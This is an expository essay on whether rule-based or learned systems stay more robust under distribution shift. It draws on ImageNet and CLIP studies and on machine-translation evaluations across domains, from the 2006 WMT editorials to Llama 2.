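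The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay within about a week. In *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), he pointed out that successful image networks have human knowledge in their design, because people built them to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. But they lacked other useful knowledge. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Pixel values vary with the light, and the network had not learned to infer true colours from them, even with tens of millions of training images. Brooks argued that collecting a training set that does teach this is just another way of building the knowledge in.

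Newer language models strengthen this reply. Companies spend billions of dollars on expert-written questions and worked answers, and Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Beren Millidge, who compared this spending to the expert systems era. Rogers similarly describes developers who once wrote hundreds of patterns and now collect hundreds of examples of each.

This is consistent with the claim that breadth brings robustness, since variety has the same effect on a model whether it comes from the open web or from paid specialists. But it weakens the contrast with rules, because if experts have to write examples for every field in which a model is meant to do well, then the model, like a set of rules, is best prepared for what someone foresaw.

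In some fields, the knowledge is exact and the data are hard to get. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some particle physics problems were nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but became workable once researchers built in the theory's symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak.

### What the view predicts

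Suppose researchers train the same translation model on increasingly varied text and test it each time on medical leaflets. When trained only on parliamentary speeches, it should lose more accuracy than a rule-based translator, as expected on the first view. Adding news, film subtitles and web pages should shrink that disadvantage and eventually reverse it. Adding more parliamentary speeches should help much less. The HANS results look a little like this, since GPT-4 did well on most of the sentence pairs that BERT had got wrong. However, GPT-4 differs from BERT in much more than the variety of its training text.

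The reversal should come early for misspelt words, which are common on the web. It should come late or never for one company's internal invoice code, or for weather more extreme than any on record, because broader data of the usual kind would still not include them.

The prediction is hardest to test on models trained on the broadest data because, as Sutton noted, a domain that is new to the researchers may have been in the training data. An office that translates confidential files therefore cannot assume that a high score on public text will carry over to them. The problem can be ignored when an office translates public leaflets and only needs the translations to be good.

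## The case that the split between rules and learning explains little

In the taxi example, whether the dispatcher's rule or the fitted line did better depended on the assumption behind the rule and the trips used to fit the line. The same numbers would have produced the same errors whether a person or an algorithm had chosen them.

The third view, which extends this to systems in general, is that robustness depends on how accurate a system was before the change, how varied the data behind it were, and how well its built-in assumptions fit the particular change. Someone who knew these three things would learn little more about the system's robustness from knowing whether it is rule-based or learned.

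### A second test for ImageNet models

The evidence on starting accuracy comes mainly from image recognition, where researchers can test hundreds of models on the same pictures. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from Flickr and paid workers to check them. Accuracy dropped anyway. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and a straight line predicted each one's new accuracy from its old one, in per cent:

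new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

One of the systems was feature-engineered. It used Fisher vectors, the best method on ImageNet before neural networks, and fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. That loss of 11.0 points is close to the best network's 10.7, so hand-designed features gave it no obvious protection. (Designed and learned methods of image reconstruction have also shown similar drops.)

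The same researchers suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose each classifier has a single skill *s*, each picture has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a right answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. A harder test set has a higher μ for every classifier, so all the scores fall together and the order stays the same, wherever each classifier's skill came from. But the explanation fails if one classifier recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass, because a single number can't describe both skills.

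### Effective robustness

If more accurate models generally do better after a shift, a high score on the new data may reflect nothing more than a high score on the old. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy that the trend line predicts:

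ρ = accuracy after − β(accuracy before)

The function β is the trend line fitted to ordinary models. In an invented example using the ImageNet line above, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 68% and another's from 60% to 48%, so both lose 12 points. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for the first and 46.4% for the second. Their effective robustness is therefore −0.6 and +1.6 points, which means the second did slightly better than expected.

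Whether Fisher vectors look unusually robust depends on which line is used to predict their accuracy. The straight line predicts 18.8%, which would make their 24.1% look impressive, but a straight line fits poorly at low accuracies. If the accuracies are first converted with the inverse of Φ, as the skill formula suggests, a line through AlexNet and the best network predicts about 25%, and the advantage disappears.

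Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust. Most of these features gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Models hardened against tiny malicious changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with neighbouring video frames, but their accuracy on those frames averaged 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary models.

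Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and even that was unreliable. One model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse under shift than its accuracy on the standard test predicted. The quantity of data alone did not explain the gains either. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as a thirty-second of the full set, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

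*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models. Besides neural networks, these included nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar stored picture, and random forests, which combine many learned decision trees. On one new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a single line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in converted accuracy among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. These very different methods share a line, which is the best evidence that starting accuracy matters more than the kind of system, at least for shifts like these.

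### What made CLIP robust

The clearest exception to the ImageNet line was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with text from the web. It lost about 6 points on the second ImageNet test set, while most models lost 12. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues investigated which ones mattered in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

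Researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend line, well below CLIP. Starting from CLIP's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Next, the researchers trained a network on the pictures alone from a collection of 14.8 million captioned pictures on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They then trained it to classify images using the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection, including the text, scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the model trained without a language model kept almost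 all the robustness.

Another possible cause of CLIP's effective robustness was its training objective, which rewards the network for matching pictures to their own captions. Similar objectives gave little or no effective robustness when the training pictures came from ImageNet. Changing the wording of the class descriptions given to CLIP sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Since earlier work had ruled out the number of training pictures, Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was their variety.

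Later experiments support this conclusion with some qualifications. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on collections of similar size but different variety. Models trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of test sketches correctly. When the training data also included clip art, paintings and other styles, but still no sketches, the figure rose to 30.1%. Including sketches of the test classes raised it to 44.3%. Variety did not help with very crude drawings from a guessing game. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust with more varied data, but CLIP remained more robust than they were, so the training method probably matters more than Fang and colleagues found.

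Adding more data of the right kind can even lower accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested on sketches of others, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes it had seen as sketches in training. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

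CLIP's training data may have included the styles in these tests. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about web-scale training data in general. Kempf and colleagues report that removing all non-photographic images from CLIP's training data reduced its performance on shifted data to about the level of ImageNet-trained models.

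Supporters of broad training can also cite all these results. The two views differ on whether breadth benefits only learned models. On the third view, a rule writer who studied leaflets, chat messages and speeches should also produce a more robust translator than one who studied only speeches. The CLIP experiments cannot test this, because every system in them was a learned model.

### Authorship, form and data

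Comparisons of "rules" with "learning" usually combine three differences: who or what wrote the system, whether it consists of discrete rules or numerical weights, and what data shaped it. The first two can vary separately:

| | Discrete rules | Numerical weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Set by people** | Apertium's transfer rules | Hand's equal-weight scorecard |
| **Learned from examples** | Decision trees, inductive logic programs | Neural translators |

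Data shape all four. A learned system's data are its training examples, and a hand-written system's data are the cases its authors knew about or looked up.

Inductive logic programming, which learns if–then rules from examples, shows why a system's form alone does not make it robust. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) gives the example of learning which numbers are even. The program receives zero, the relation "comes one after", and lists of even and odd numbers. A correct answer is that zero is even, and so is any number two above an even number.

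A classic learner of this kind must find rules that yield every positive example and no negative one. If someone wrongly lists 5 as even, that single error forces the learner to reject the correct rules, because they do not yield 5. The error would not have affected a mathematician writing the same rules by hand, so the protection against training noise came from who wrote the rules, not from their form.

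Evans and Grefenstette's own system also produces readable rules, but it assigns weights to candidate rules and adjusts them to reduce the total error. A wrong label therefore adds to the error without excluding the correct rules. The system performed reasonably well with up to 20% of its training examples mislabelled.

Whether a model is an explicit rule or a network can matter for other kinds of change. Evans and Grefenstette point out that networks trained to add 10-digit numbers may still work on 20-digit numbers but do much worse on 100-digit ones, while an explicit rule for carrying works at any length. Explicit rules have this advantage whether they are learned or written by hand.

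People can also build an assumption into a neural network, and whether it helps depends on what changes in the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes networks learning a quantity that depends only on the distance from a central point. One type had rotational symmetry built in, so it ignored direction. Its error was 0.049 at familiar angles and 0.046 at new ones. At new distances, where it had to rely on what it had learned, its error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of a network without the symmetry. The assumption was true in both tests, but it only covered the change in angle.

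Sometimes a learned model's weakness comes from a part that people designed. CLIP models do badly when random noise affects the pixels, and *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traces much of this to the constants that CLIP's developers used to rescale pixel values. Substituting another model's constants made CLIP more robust. Anyone who classified CLIP simply as "learned" would have wrongly attributed this weakness to learning.

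### Where the trends fail

The accuracy trends come almost entirely from models that learned from the source data. One result from Miller and colleagues suggests that hand-written rules might not follow these trends. They applied models trained on ImageNet, which contains all ten CIFAR-10 classes, to CIFAR-10 without further training. These models formed a separate line, on which accuracy fell less between the original test set and its newer version. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting a model to the source data. This is consistent with a 2006 comparison in which a rule-based translator lost no quality on a new domain.

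The objection is a good one, but it does not show that rules are special, because the models that deviated from the line were neural networks. Two CLIP models that had not trained on CIFAR-10 ended up only slightly above the ordinary line, so skipping that training did not always help much. Rule writers also usually test and revise their rules on source texts, which is a slower kind of fitting.

Even among learned models, starting accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy after some shifts. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT 100 times, and the resulting models varied in a similar way. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports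 that, among models within one point of each other in accuracy, those that relied more on the relevant visual evidence lost 4–7% less after a shift.

The relationship can also reverse. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, trained many classifiers on the tissue slides and found that, past a certain point, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals came with lower accuracy at the new one. They found similar reversals on four of five other datasets, and argued that earlier studies had missed them because they tested too narrow a range of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal.

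An average can hide such cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined models that decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. Across all 71,433 X-rays from a new source, the models' accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy after it. A search program found 55,000 of these X-rays on which the correlation was −0.60. Because the program was designed to find such a reversal, the researchers measured it on models that the search had not used. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and picking the hardest images produced almost no correlation.

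Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that the trend appears on most popular tests because these tests do not change the shortcuts that would hurt a model. If they are right, the trend is strong evidence about mild shifts but weak evidence about shifts that break a shortcut, such as the cow on the beach.

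Even when the kind of shift stays the same, its strength can change the ranking. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten increasing levels of noise to pictures of handwritten digits and compared training methods meant to improve robustness. These are the average accuracies of a small network trained with two of the methods, using the models that did best at level 4:

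| Method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

CAD was slightly ahead at level 4 and more than 10 points behind at level 6, so testing at only one of these levels would have led to the wrong choice of method for the other. Pretraining did not remove the problem. CLIP models adapted to a new task could perform much worse under even a mild shift if that kind of shift was rare in their pretraining data.

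### What the view predicts

These failures count against starting accuracy as a general explanation. They are less damaging to the claim about fit, since a model that relies on grass makes an assumption that does not fit the beach. But "fit" can become an empty explanation if people judge it only after seeing the results. It counts as evidence only if they judge it beforehand. They could do this for the rotationally symmetric network, because its design already showed that it would cope with new angles, though not with new distances.

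A fair test would compare two translators, one using rules written by a grammarian and the other a neural network, both developed from the same million words of parliamentary speeches until they scored equally well on further speeches. The third view predicts that neither approach would then have a consistent advantage across new kinds of text, or across other tasks such as parsing and reading invoices, and it would be wrong if one did. The rules might lose less accuracy on long sentences with familiar grammar and more on misspelt messages.

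Real comparisons are rarely this fair. A large language model is trained on far more text than any grammarian could read, so if it beats a rule-based translator on medical leaflets, the result alone doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from learning and how much from the breadth of the training text.

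## Translating text from an unfamiliar domain

In 2006, a translation competition compared rule-based and learned systems on a new domain, partly by accident. Fourteen teams prepared systems to translate between English and French, German or Spanish. The organisers gave them about 700,000 sentence pairs per language from the European Parliament for training. Most entries were phrase-based statistical systems, but the French company Systran entered its commercial rule-based translator, which it had not tuned to parliamentary text.

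The teams expected to be tested on more speeches from the Parliament. As Koehn and Monz explain in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (2006), the organisers decided very late to add 1,064 sentences from 29 editorials on the Project Syndicate website, without telling the teams. The shift was fairly mild, since the editorials were also mostly political. Even in German, only 3.4% of the words in the editorials were missing from the training text, compared with 0.7% in the speeches.

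Average BLEU over all the systems nevertheless fell from 26.6 to 20.4. Human judges also rated adequacy, or how much of the original meaning a translation conveys, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.58 to 3.08. Koehn and Monz report that every system except Systran did considerably worse on the editorials.

The contrast was clearest in translation out of English:

| Direction and text | Systran's BLEU | Statistical systems' BLEU | Systran's relative adequacy | Systran's adequacy rank |
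|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, speeches | 25.1 | 31.4–31.9 | −0.01 | 2–7 of 7 |
| English–French, editorials | 25.3 | 22.8–23.7 | +0.50 | 1 of 7 |
| English–German, speeches | 9.8 | 13.4–18.2 | −0.08 | 5–6 of 7 |
| English–German, editorials | 10.8 | 6.6–11.0 | +0.47 | 1 of 7 |

A rank of 2–7 means there were too few judgements to place Systran more exactly. Systran also translated from French and German into English, where its BLEU score fell by 2.0 and 0.3 points, while the statistical systems lost between 6.3 and 10.2 points.

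The adequacy scores in the table are relative to the other systems. Each judge scored five translations of the same sentence side by side, and Koehn and Monz then subtracted the judge's average for that sentence from each score. Suppose Systran and four other systems all get a 3 on a sentence from a speech. Systran's relative score is 0. If Systran gets another 3 on a sentence from an editorial while the others drop to 2, the average is 2.2 and Systran's relative score rises to +0.8, although its translation is no better.

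Systran's gain of about half a point therefore does not show that it translated editorials better than speeches. It would have gained roughly that much if its quality stayed the same while the average fell by half a point, as the raw scores did. The raw scores are not a fixed standard either, because judges tended to use them to rank the translations in front of them, so the best of five muddled translations might get a 4.

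People who favour hand-built knowledge would say that Systran held steady because French grammar is the same in an editorial as in a speech. Another possible explanation is that Systran had no special advantage on the speeches to lose, because its developers had not fitted it to them. A statistical system trained on a third kind of text might have been just as steady. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would have needed a second version of Systran adapted to parliamentary text.

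### Why BLEU undervalued the rule-based system

On the speeches, Systran had the lowest BLEU score in every translation direction it entered, even where the judges preferred it to a statistical system. From English to German, a system from Valencia scored 13.4 BLEU and Systran scored 9.8, but the Valencia system had the lower relative adequacy, at −0.84 compared with −0.08 for Systran.

Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU is very sensitive to jargon. The statistical systems had learned the Parliament's usual wording from about 15 million words of its own translations, so their output matched the reference translations in places where Systran used synonyms. This advantage shrank on the editorials, whose translators had different habits.

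Koehn and Monz point out that this cannot be the whole explanation. On the French–English editorials, Systran was among the best systems for both adequacy and fluency, yet only one statistical system had a lower BLEU score. BLEU also measures grammar only indirectly, through short sequences of words, which may put a system with good grammar but unusual wording at a disadvantage on any text.

BLEU therefore probably overstates how much worse the statistical systems became. When they translated from English to French, their scores fell by 8 to 9 points, partly because they lost an advantage in wording. The judges' scores also fell, which suggests that the translations conveyed less of the meaning too.

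### News articles in 2008

Two years later, the organisers planned a change of domain in advance. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) describes a test on 90 news articles from late 2007, which hired translators put into five other languages. The organisers kept a parliamentary test for comparison and added seven commercial rule-based systems to the entries from 23 research groups. More than 100 people took part in the judging, which included ranking translations of the same sentence from best to worst.

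Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared the rule-based systems as a group with all the others. The rule-based group generally did better on news and on translation into German. The researchers inferred that statistical translation works best when it has suitable tuning data and when the two languages differ less in word order than German and English do. The statistical teams had a smaller collection of political commentary to train on, but no team had news articles for tuning.

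Word order is a separate explanation for part of the rule-based lead, since German verbs go to the end of a clause in speeches and news alike. One set of results helps to separate it from the change of domain. Judges compared English translations of the news articles from all the source languages together. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a system's translation was at least as good as its competitor's:

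| Source language | Commercial rule-based systems | Best single statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| German | 49–63% | 47% |
| French | 61–71% | 70% |

Every commercial rule-based system beat the best statistical one at translating news from German. The best systems of each kind performed about equally well from French, whose word order is closer to English. Rule-based systems therefore had a clear lead on news only where the grammar was also difficult. Even from French, they compared better with statistical systems on news than on the 2006 speeches, where Systran ranked ninth of ten for adequacy.

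The 2008 results cover several rule-based products, so they are better evidence than Systran's performance alone. They share a weakness with the 2006 results, since the developers had not built these products around parliamentary speeches. Commercial developers had presumably also worked with many kinds of customers' texts over the years. On the third view, that variety could explain the products' steadiness just as well as the rules do.

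### Five domains, neural against phrase-based

By 2017, neural translators were replacing phrase-based ones. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested how well both kinds translated text from unfamiliar domains. They collected German–English sentence pairs from five very different domains: law, medicine, software (IT), the Koran and film subtitles. They trained one neural and one phrase-based system on each domain, plus one of each on all five combined, then tested every system on every domain.

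The older system in this study was statistical, not rule-based, and learned its phrase table from the same sentence pairs as the neural system. The study therefore compares a feature-engineered system with a learned model and does not test hand-written grammar, although people often cite it as evidence that older methods are more robust.

Each column below stands for one set of training text. Each cell gives the neural system's BLEU score first and the phrase-based system's second:

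| Tested on | Trained on all five | Trained on law | Trained on medical | Trained on IT | Trained on Koran | Trained on subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30.5 / 32.8 | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 |
| Medical | 45.1 / 42.2 | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 |
| IT | 35.3 / 44.7 | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 |
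| Koran | 17.9 / 17.9 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 |
| Subtitles | 26.4 / 20.8 | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 |

When tested on the domains they were trained on, the systems scored similarly, with the neural systems averaging 30.9 and the phrase-based ones 31.7. Over the 20 combinations in which the test domain was new, the neural systems averaged 3.9 and the phrase-based ones 6.8. The neural system scored higher in only three of those 20: from IT to medical text, from IT to the Koran and from subtitles to the Koran. Its largest lead was 1.2 points.

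The phrase-based systems were more robust, scoring about 3 points higher on average on a new domain, but both kinds were close to useless there. Training on all five domains brought both kinds back to an average of about 31, a gain of roughly 25 points or more. Training text from the right domain mattered far more than the choice of method, although a domain in the training data is no longer new.

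Some of the neural systems may have had too little data. In a separate English–Spanish experiment, Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system on increasing amounts of text. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words, and with 386 million it scored 31.1 to the other's 28.4. The IT collection had only 3 million words and the Koran collection about 10 million. But the subtitles had 114 million, and the phrase-based system trained on them still did better than the neural one on three of the other four domains.

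The neural and phrase-based systems also failed differently. One test sentence was the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"). The neural system trained on IT text translated it as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran as "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is no more useful as a translation, but readers can tell from the untranslated German that it failed.

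The same thing happened with single unfamiliar words. In another experiment, on news text, the verb "einkesselte" (closed in on) did not occur in the training text. The phrase-based system left it in German, while the neural system wrote that the police "stabbed" the man. The neural system's mistakes were harder to spot, but it translated more of the unseen words correctly overall, 60% against 53%.

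### Fluent translations of nothing in the source

Neural translation improved quickly, and Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this had solved the problem. They used the same five domains and a newer neural design, the Transformer, on which most current language models are based. They trained a neural and a phrase-based system on medical text only:

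| Tested on | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 61.5 | 58.4 |
| Law | 25.3 | 19.8 |
| IT | 17.1 | 21.4 |
| Subtitles | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Average of the four new domains | 11.7 | 11.8 |

On new domains, the neural system had caught up with the phrase-based system in BLEU score, but a manual check found that it hallucinated far more often. Müller rated 100 sentences per domain for fluency and adequacy without knowing which system had produced each translation. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the meaning of the source. On the new domains, 35% of the neural translations were hallucinations, compared with 4% of the phrase-based ones. On medical text, the rates were 2% for the neural system and 1% for the phrase-based one.

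In one hallucination, a system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as a statement about "pharmacokinetic parameters" in patients with kidney problems. Such output gets a BLEU score close to zero, as does a garbled translation that keeps most of the meaning. Two systems with the same average score can therefore pose very different risks to a reader who knows no German.

The difference arises because a phrase-based system has to translate every part of the source, so its output always has some connection with the input. A neural translator does not have to cover every German word. If its numerical representation of the sentence is unlike any from training, the source may have little influence on the output, and the system then produces English typical of a medical leaflet.

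Unfamiliar words explain only part of the failure. About 20% of the words in the IT test and 19% in the Koran test did not occur in the medical training text, yet the neural system scored 17.1 on IT and 1.1 on the Koran.

Müller and colleagues also trained both systems on all five domains. On the four domains that had previously been unfamiliar, the neural system then averaged 35.4 and the phrase-based system 30.1. The neural system gained more from the added variety, as supporters of broad training would expect.

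The result was less discouraging for a second language pair. Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 speakers, has little training text outside law and government press releases. Systems trained on those texts were tested on blog posts. The neural system's score fell from 52.5 to 18.9, and the phrase-based system's fell from 45.2 to 15.5. The neural system lost more points but a slightly smaller share of its score, and it still scored higher on the blogs.

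Attempts to improve the neural system had modest success. Reconstruction reduced hallucinations the most, from 35% to 29%. It trains a system to recover the source sentence from its own translation, which penalises omissions. Another method, which varies how words are split into pieces during training, made the output more fluent, but the hallucination rate was 37%. All the neural versions still conveyed less of the meaning than the phrase-based system.

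### Training only on correct beginnings

One cause of hallucination lies in how developers train neural translators. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, traced part of the problem to the standard training objective. For a source sentence *x* with the human translation *y*, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

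Here yₜ is the word at position *t*. During training, the model predicts yₜ from the correct preceding words, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained only on correct preceding words may rely on them too heavily, and it has not been trained to recover from errors in them.

Wang and Sennrich give an example in which a system trained on medical text translated the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". Sentences in medical leaflets often begin with "Do not", and once the system had produced those words, a warning was a natural continuation.

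To test the idea, they continued the training of such systems with a different objective, called minimum risk training:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y)

Each ỹ is a complete translation that the model produced, and Δ measures how far it is from the human translation, here as one minus a version of BLEU. The sum is over a small sample of these translations, four in these experiments. The model therefore trains on its own output, including translations that begin badly, and learns to make the worse ones less probable.

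On the new domains, this reduced hallucinations from 33% to 26% in the better of two baseline systems and from 35% to 29% in the other. The better system's BLEU score rose from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical text, the original domain, its score went from 58.9 to 58.8, so a developer who tested only there would have seen no reason to change the objective. The sentence about finding him became "We have found it", which is nearly right.

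Wang and Sennrich also examined why a wrong start goes uncorrected. For sentences from the new domains, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the human translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The human translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the later words of a hallucination did not lower its probability relative to a correct translation.

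Minimum risk training widened the gap in probability between good translations and hallucinations at the later words. Even a small gap compounds over a sentence. If each word of a hallucination were 10% less probable than the matching word of a good translation, the hallucination would be only about a third as probable after ten words.

This also explains why neural translators can hallucinate more when they consider more candidate translations, even though considering more ought to help. They usually keep several partial translations as they work and finally pick the most probable one. When Wang and Sennrich raised the number kept from 1 to 50, the hallucination rate on the new domains rose from 27% to 39%. Keeping more candidates makes a hallucination less likely to be discarded because of its improbable opening. After minimum risk training, the rate rose from 24% to 32%.

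Exposure bias explains only part of the weakness, since about a quarter of the translations were still hallucinations under the new objective. But the experiment shows that some of the weakness came from a particular way of training rather than from learning in general.

### Comparing all three kinds of system

None of these neural studies included a rule-based translator. The best direct comparisons of rule-based, phrase-based and neural systems come from test suites like that of Burchardt and colleagues, in which a linguist marks only one point per sentence. From German to English, the rule-based Lucy narrowly beat Google's neural system. Its lead was larger from English to German, where Lucy scored 83%, Google's neural system 76%, and Google's old phrase-based system 35%.

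Verbs again explain Lucy's lead. Of the 820 English sentences, 600 tested verb translation, and Lucy got 96% of those right. On the remaining 220, Lucy got about 47% right and Google's neural system about 59%, calculated from the published percentages. The four neural systems in the study also varied widely, scoring 47%, 56%, 63% and 73% from German to English, so being neural was a poor predictor of how well a system would do.

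Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Translation*, came closer to testing a change of domain. They compared Lucy with a phrase-based and a neural system, both trained on a mixture of general and software text. A linguist first checked how the systems translated questions and answers from an IT helpdesk into German, and then how they handled 100 sentences written to test general grammar:

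| Test | Phrase-based | Rule-based (Lucy) | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT helpdesk text | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| General test sentences | 31% | 69% | 48% |

The two tests checked different things, so the losses in this table (7 points for the rule-based system, 27 for the neural system and 45 for the phrase-based one) can't be read simply as differences in robustness. More than a quarter of the points checked in the helpdesk text were quotation marks or the ">" signs in menu paths such as "Settings > General". The phrase-based system got nearly all of these right. Lucy got only 39% of the ">" signs right, because it tended to add hyphens and turn the path into one long compound word.

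Excluding the quotation marks and ">" signs, the helpdesk scores are roughly 68% for the phrase-based system, 75% for Lucy and 68% for the neural system, so Lucy was already ahead on grammar and vocabulary before the text changed. The general sentences tested harder grammar, such as subordinate clauses and verb tenses, with only two sentences for each of 50 categories.

Test suites are good for checking how a system handles a given construction, but they do not show how much worse it does when the domain changes, because nobody has measured the same constructions in familiar and unfamiliar text. A translation can also pass a test while being useless as a whole. Sentences that isolate one point of grammar are probably close to the examples that rule writers work from, so they would count as familiar text for Lucy.

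Later versions of the suite are larger and better balanced. The German–English set in *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) has 5,560 items covering 107 phenomena. Researchers applied the suite to the WMT entries of 2018 and 2019. The suite still checks grammar and vocabulary one point at a time, so it has the same limits as a measure of robustness.

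### Large language models on the same domains

Large language models were trained on far more varied text than any of the translators above, so they are a better test of the view that broader training data makes a translator more robust. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated Koehn and Knowles's tests with Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They trained copies of it further on German–English sentence pairs from each of the five domains and compared these copies with conventional neural translators.

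The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 62.0 BLEU on law after training on legal text, about 3 points more than the conventional system. Llama 2 also did better on new domains, but its scores there still dropped sharply. In the worst case Pang and colleagues describe, a model trained on the Koran lost 40 points when tested on law.

Some of that loss probably came from differences in wording, as with Systran. When the model trained on medical text had to translate a phrase from software documentation, it wrote "Prediction method" where the reference had "Method to calculate forecast". This scores almost nothing on BLEU, though the meaning is close. The same model also made real errors, such as turning a crime scene in a film subtitle into "the scene of the accident", presumably because accidents are more common than crimes in medical text. The rest of that sentence was right, so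 the error was much less severe than "Switches to paused". A few chosen examples cannot show how often each kind of error occurred.

Broader training helped here too, especially in the larger model. Pang and colleagues trained one copy of each model on all five domains. On the Koran, the general 7-billion-parameter copy scored 1.7 points lower than the copy that specialised in it. With 13 billion parameters, the gap was only 0.3 points, and the general copy beat the specialists on all the other domains.

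Llama 2 remained weak on rare words. In one of the lowest frequency bands, it translated 35% of words correctly, compared with 42% for a conventional translation system, and it also left more words out. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the conventional system had trained on 10 million sentence pairs and Llama 2 on only 100,000. The weakness still matters for new domains, because much of their vocabulary is rare elsewhere.

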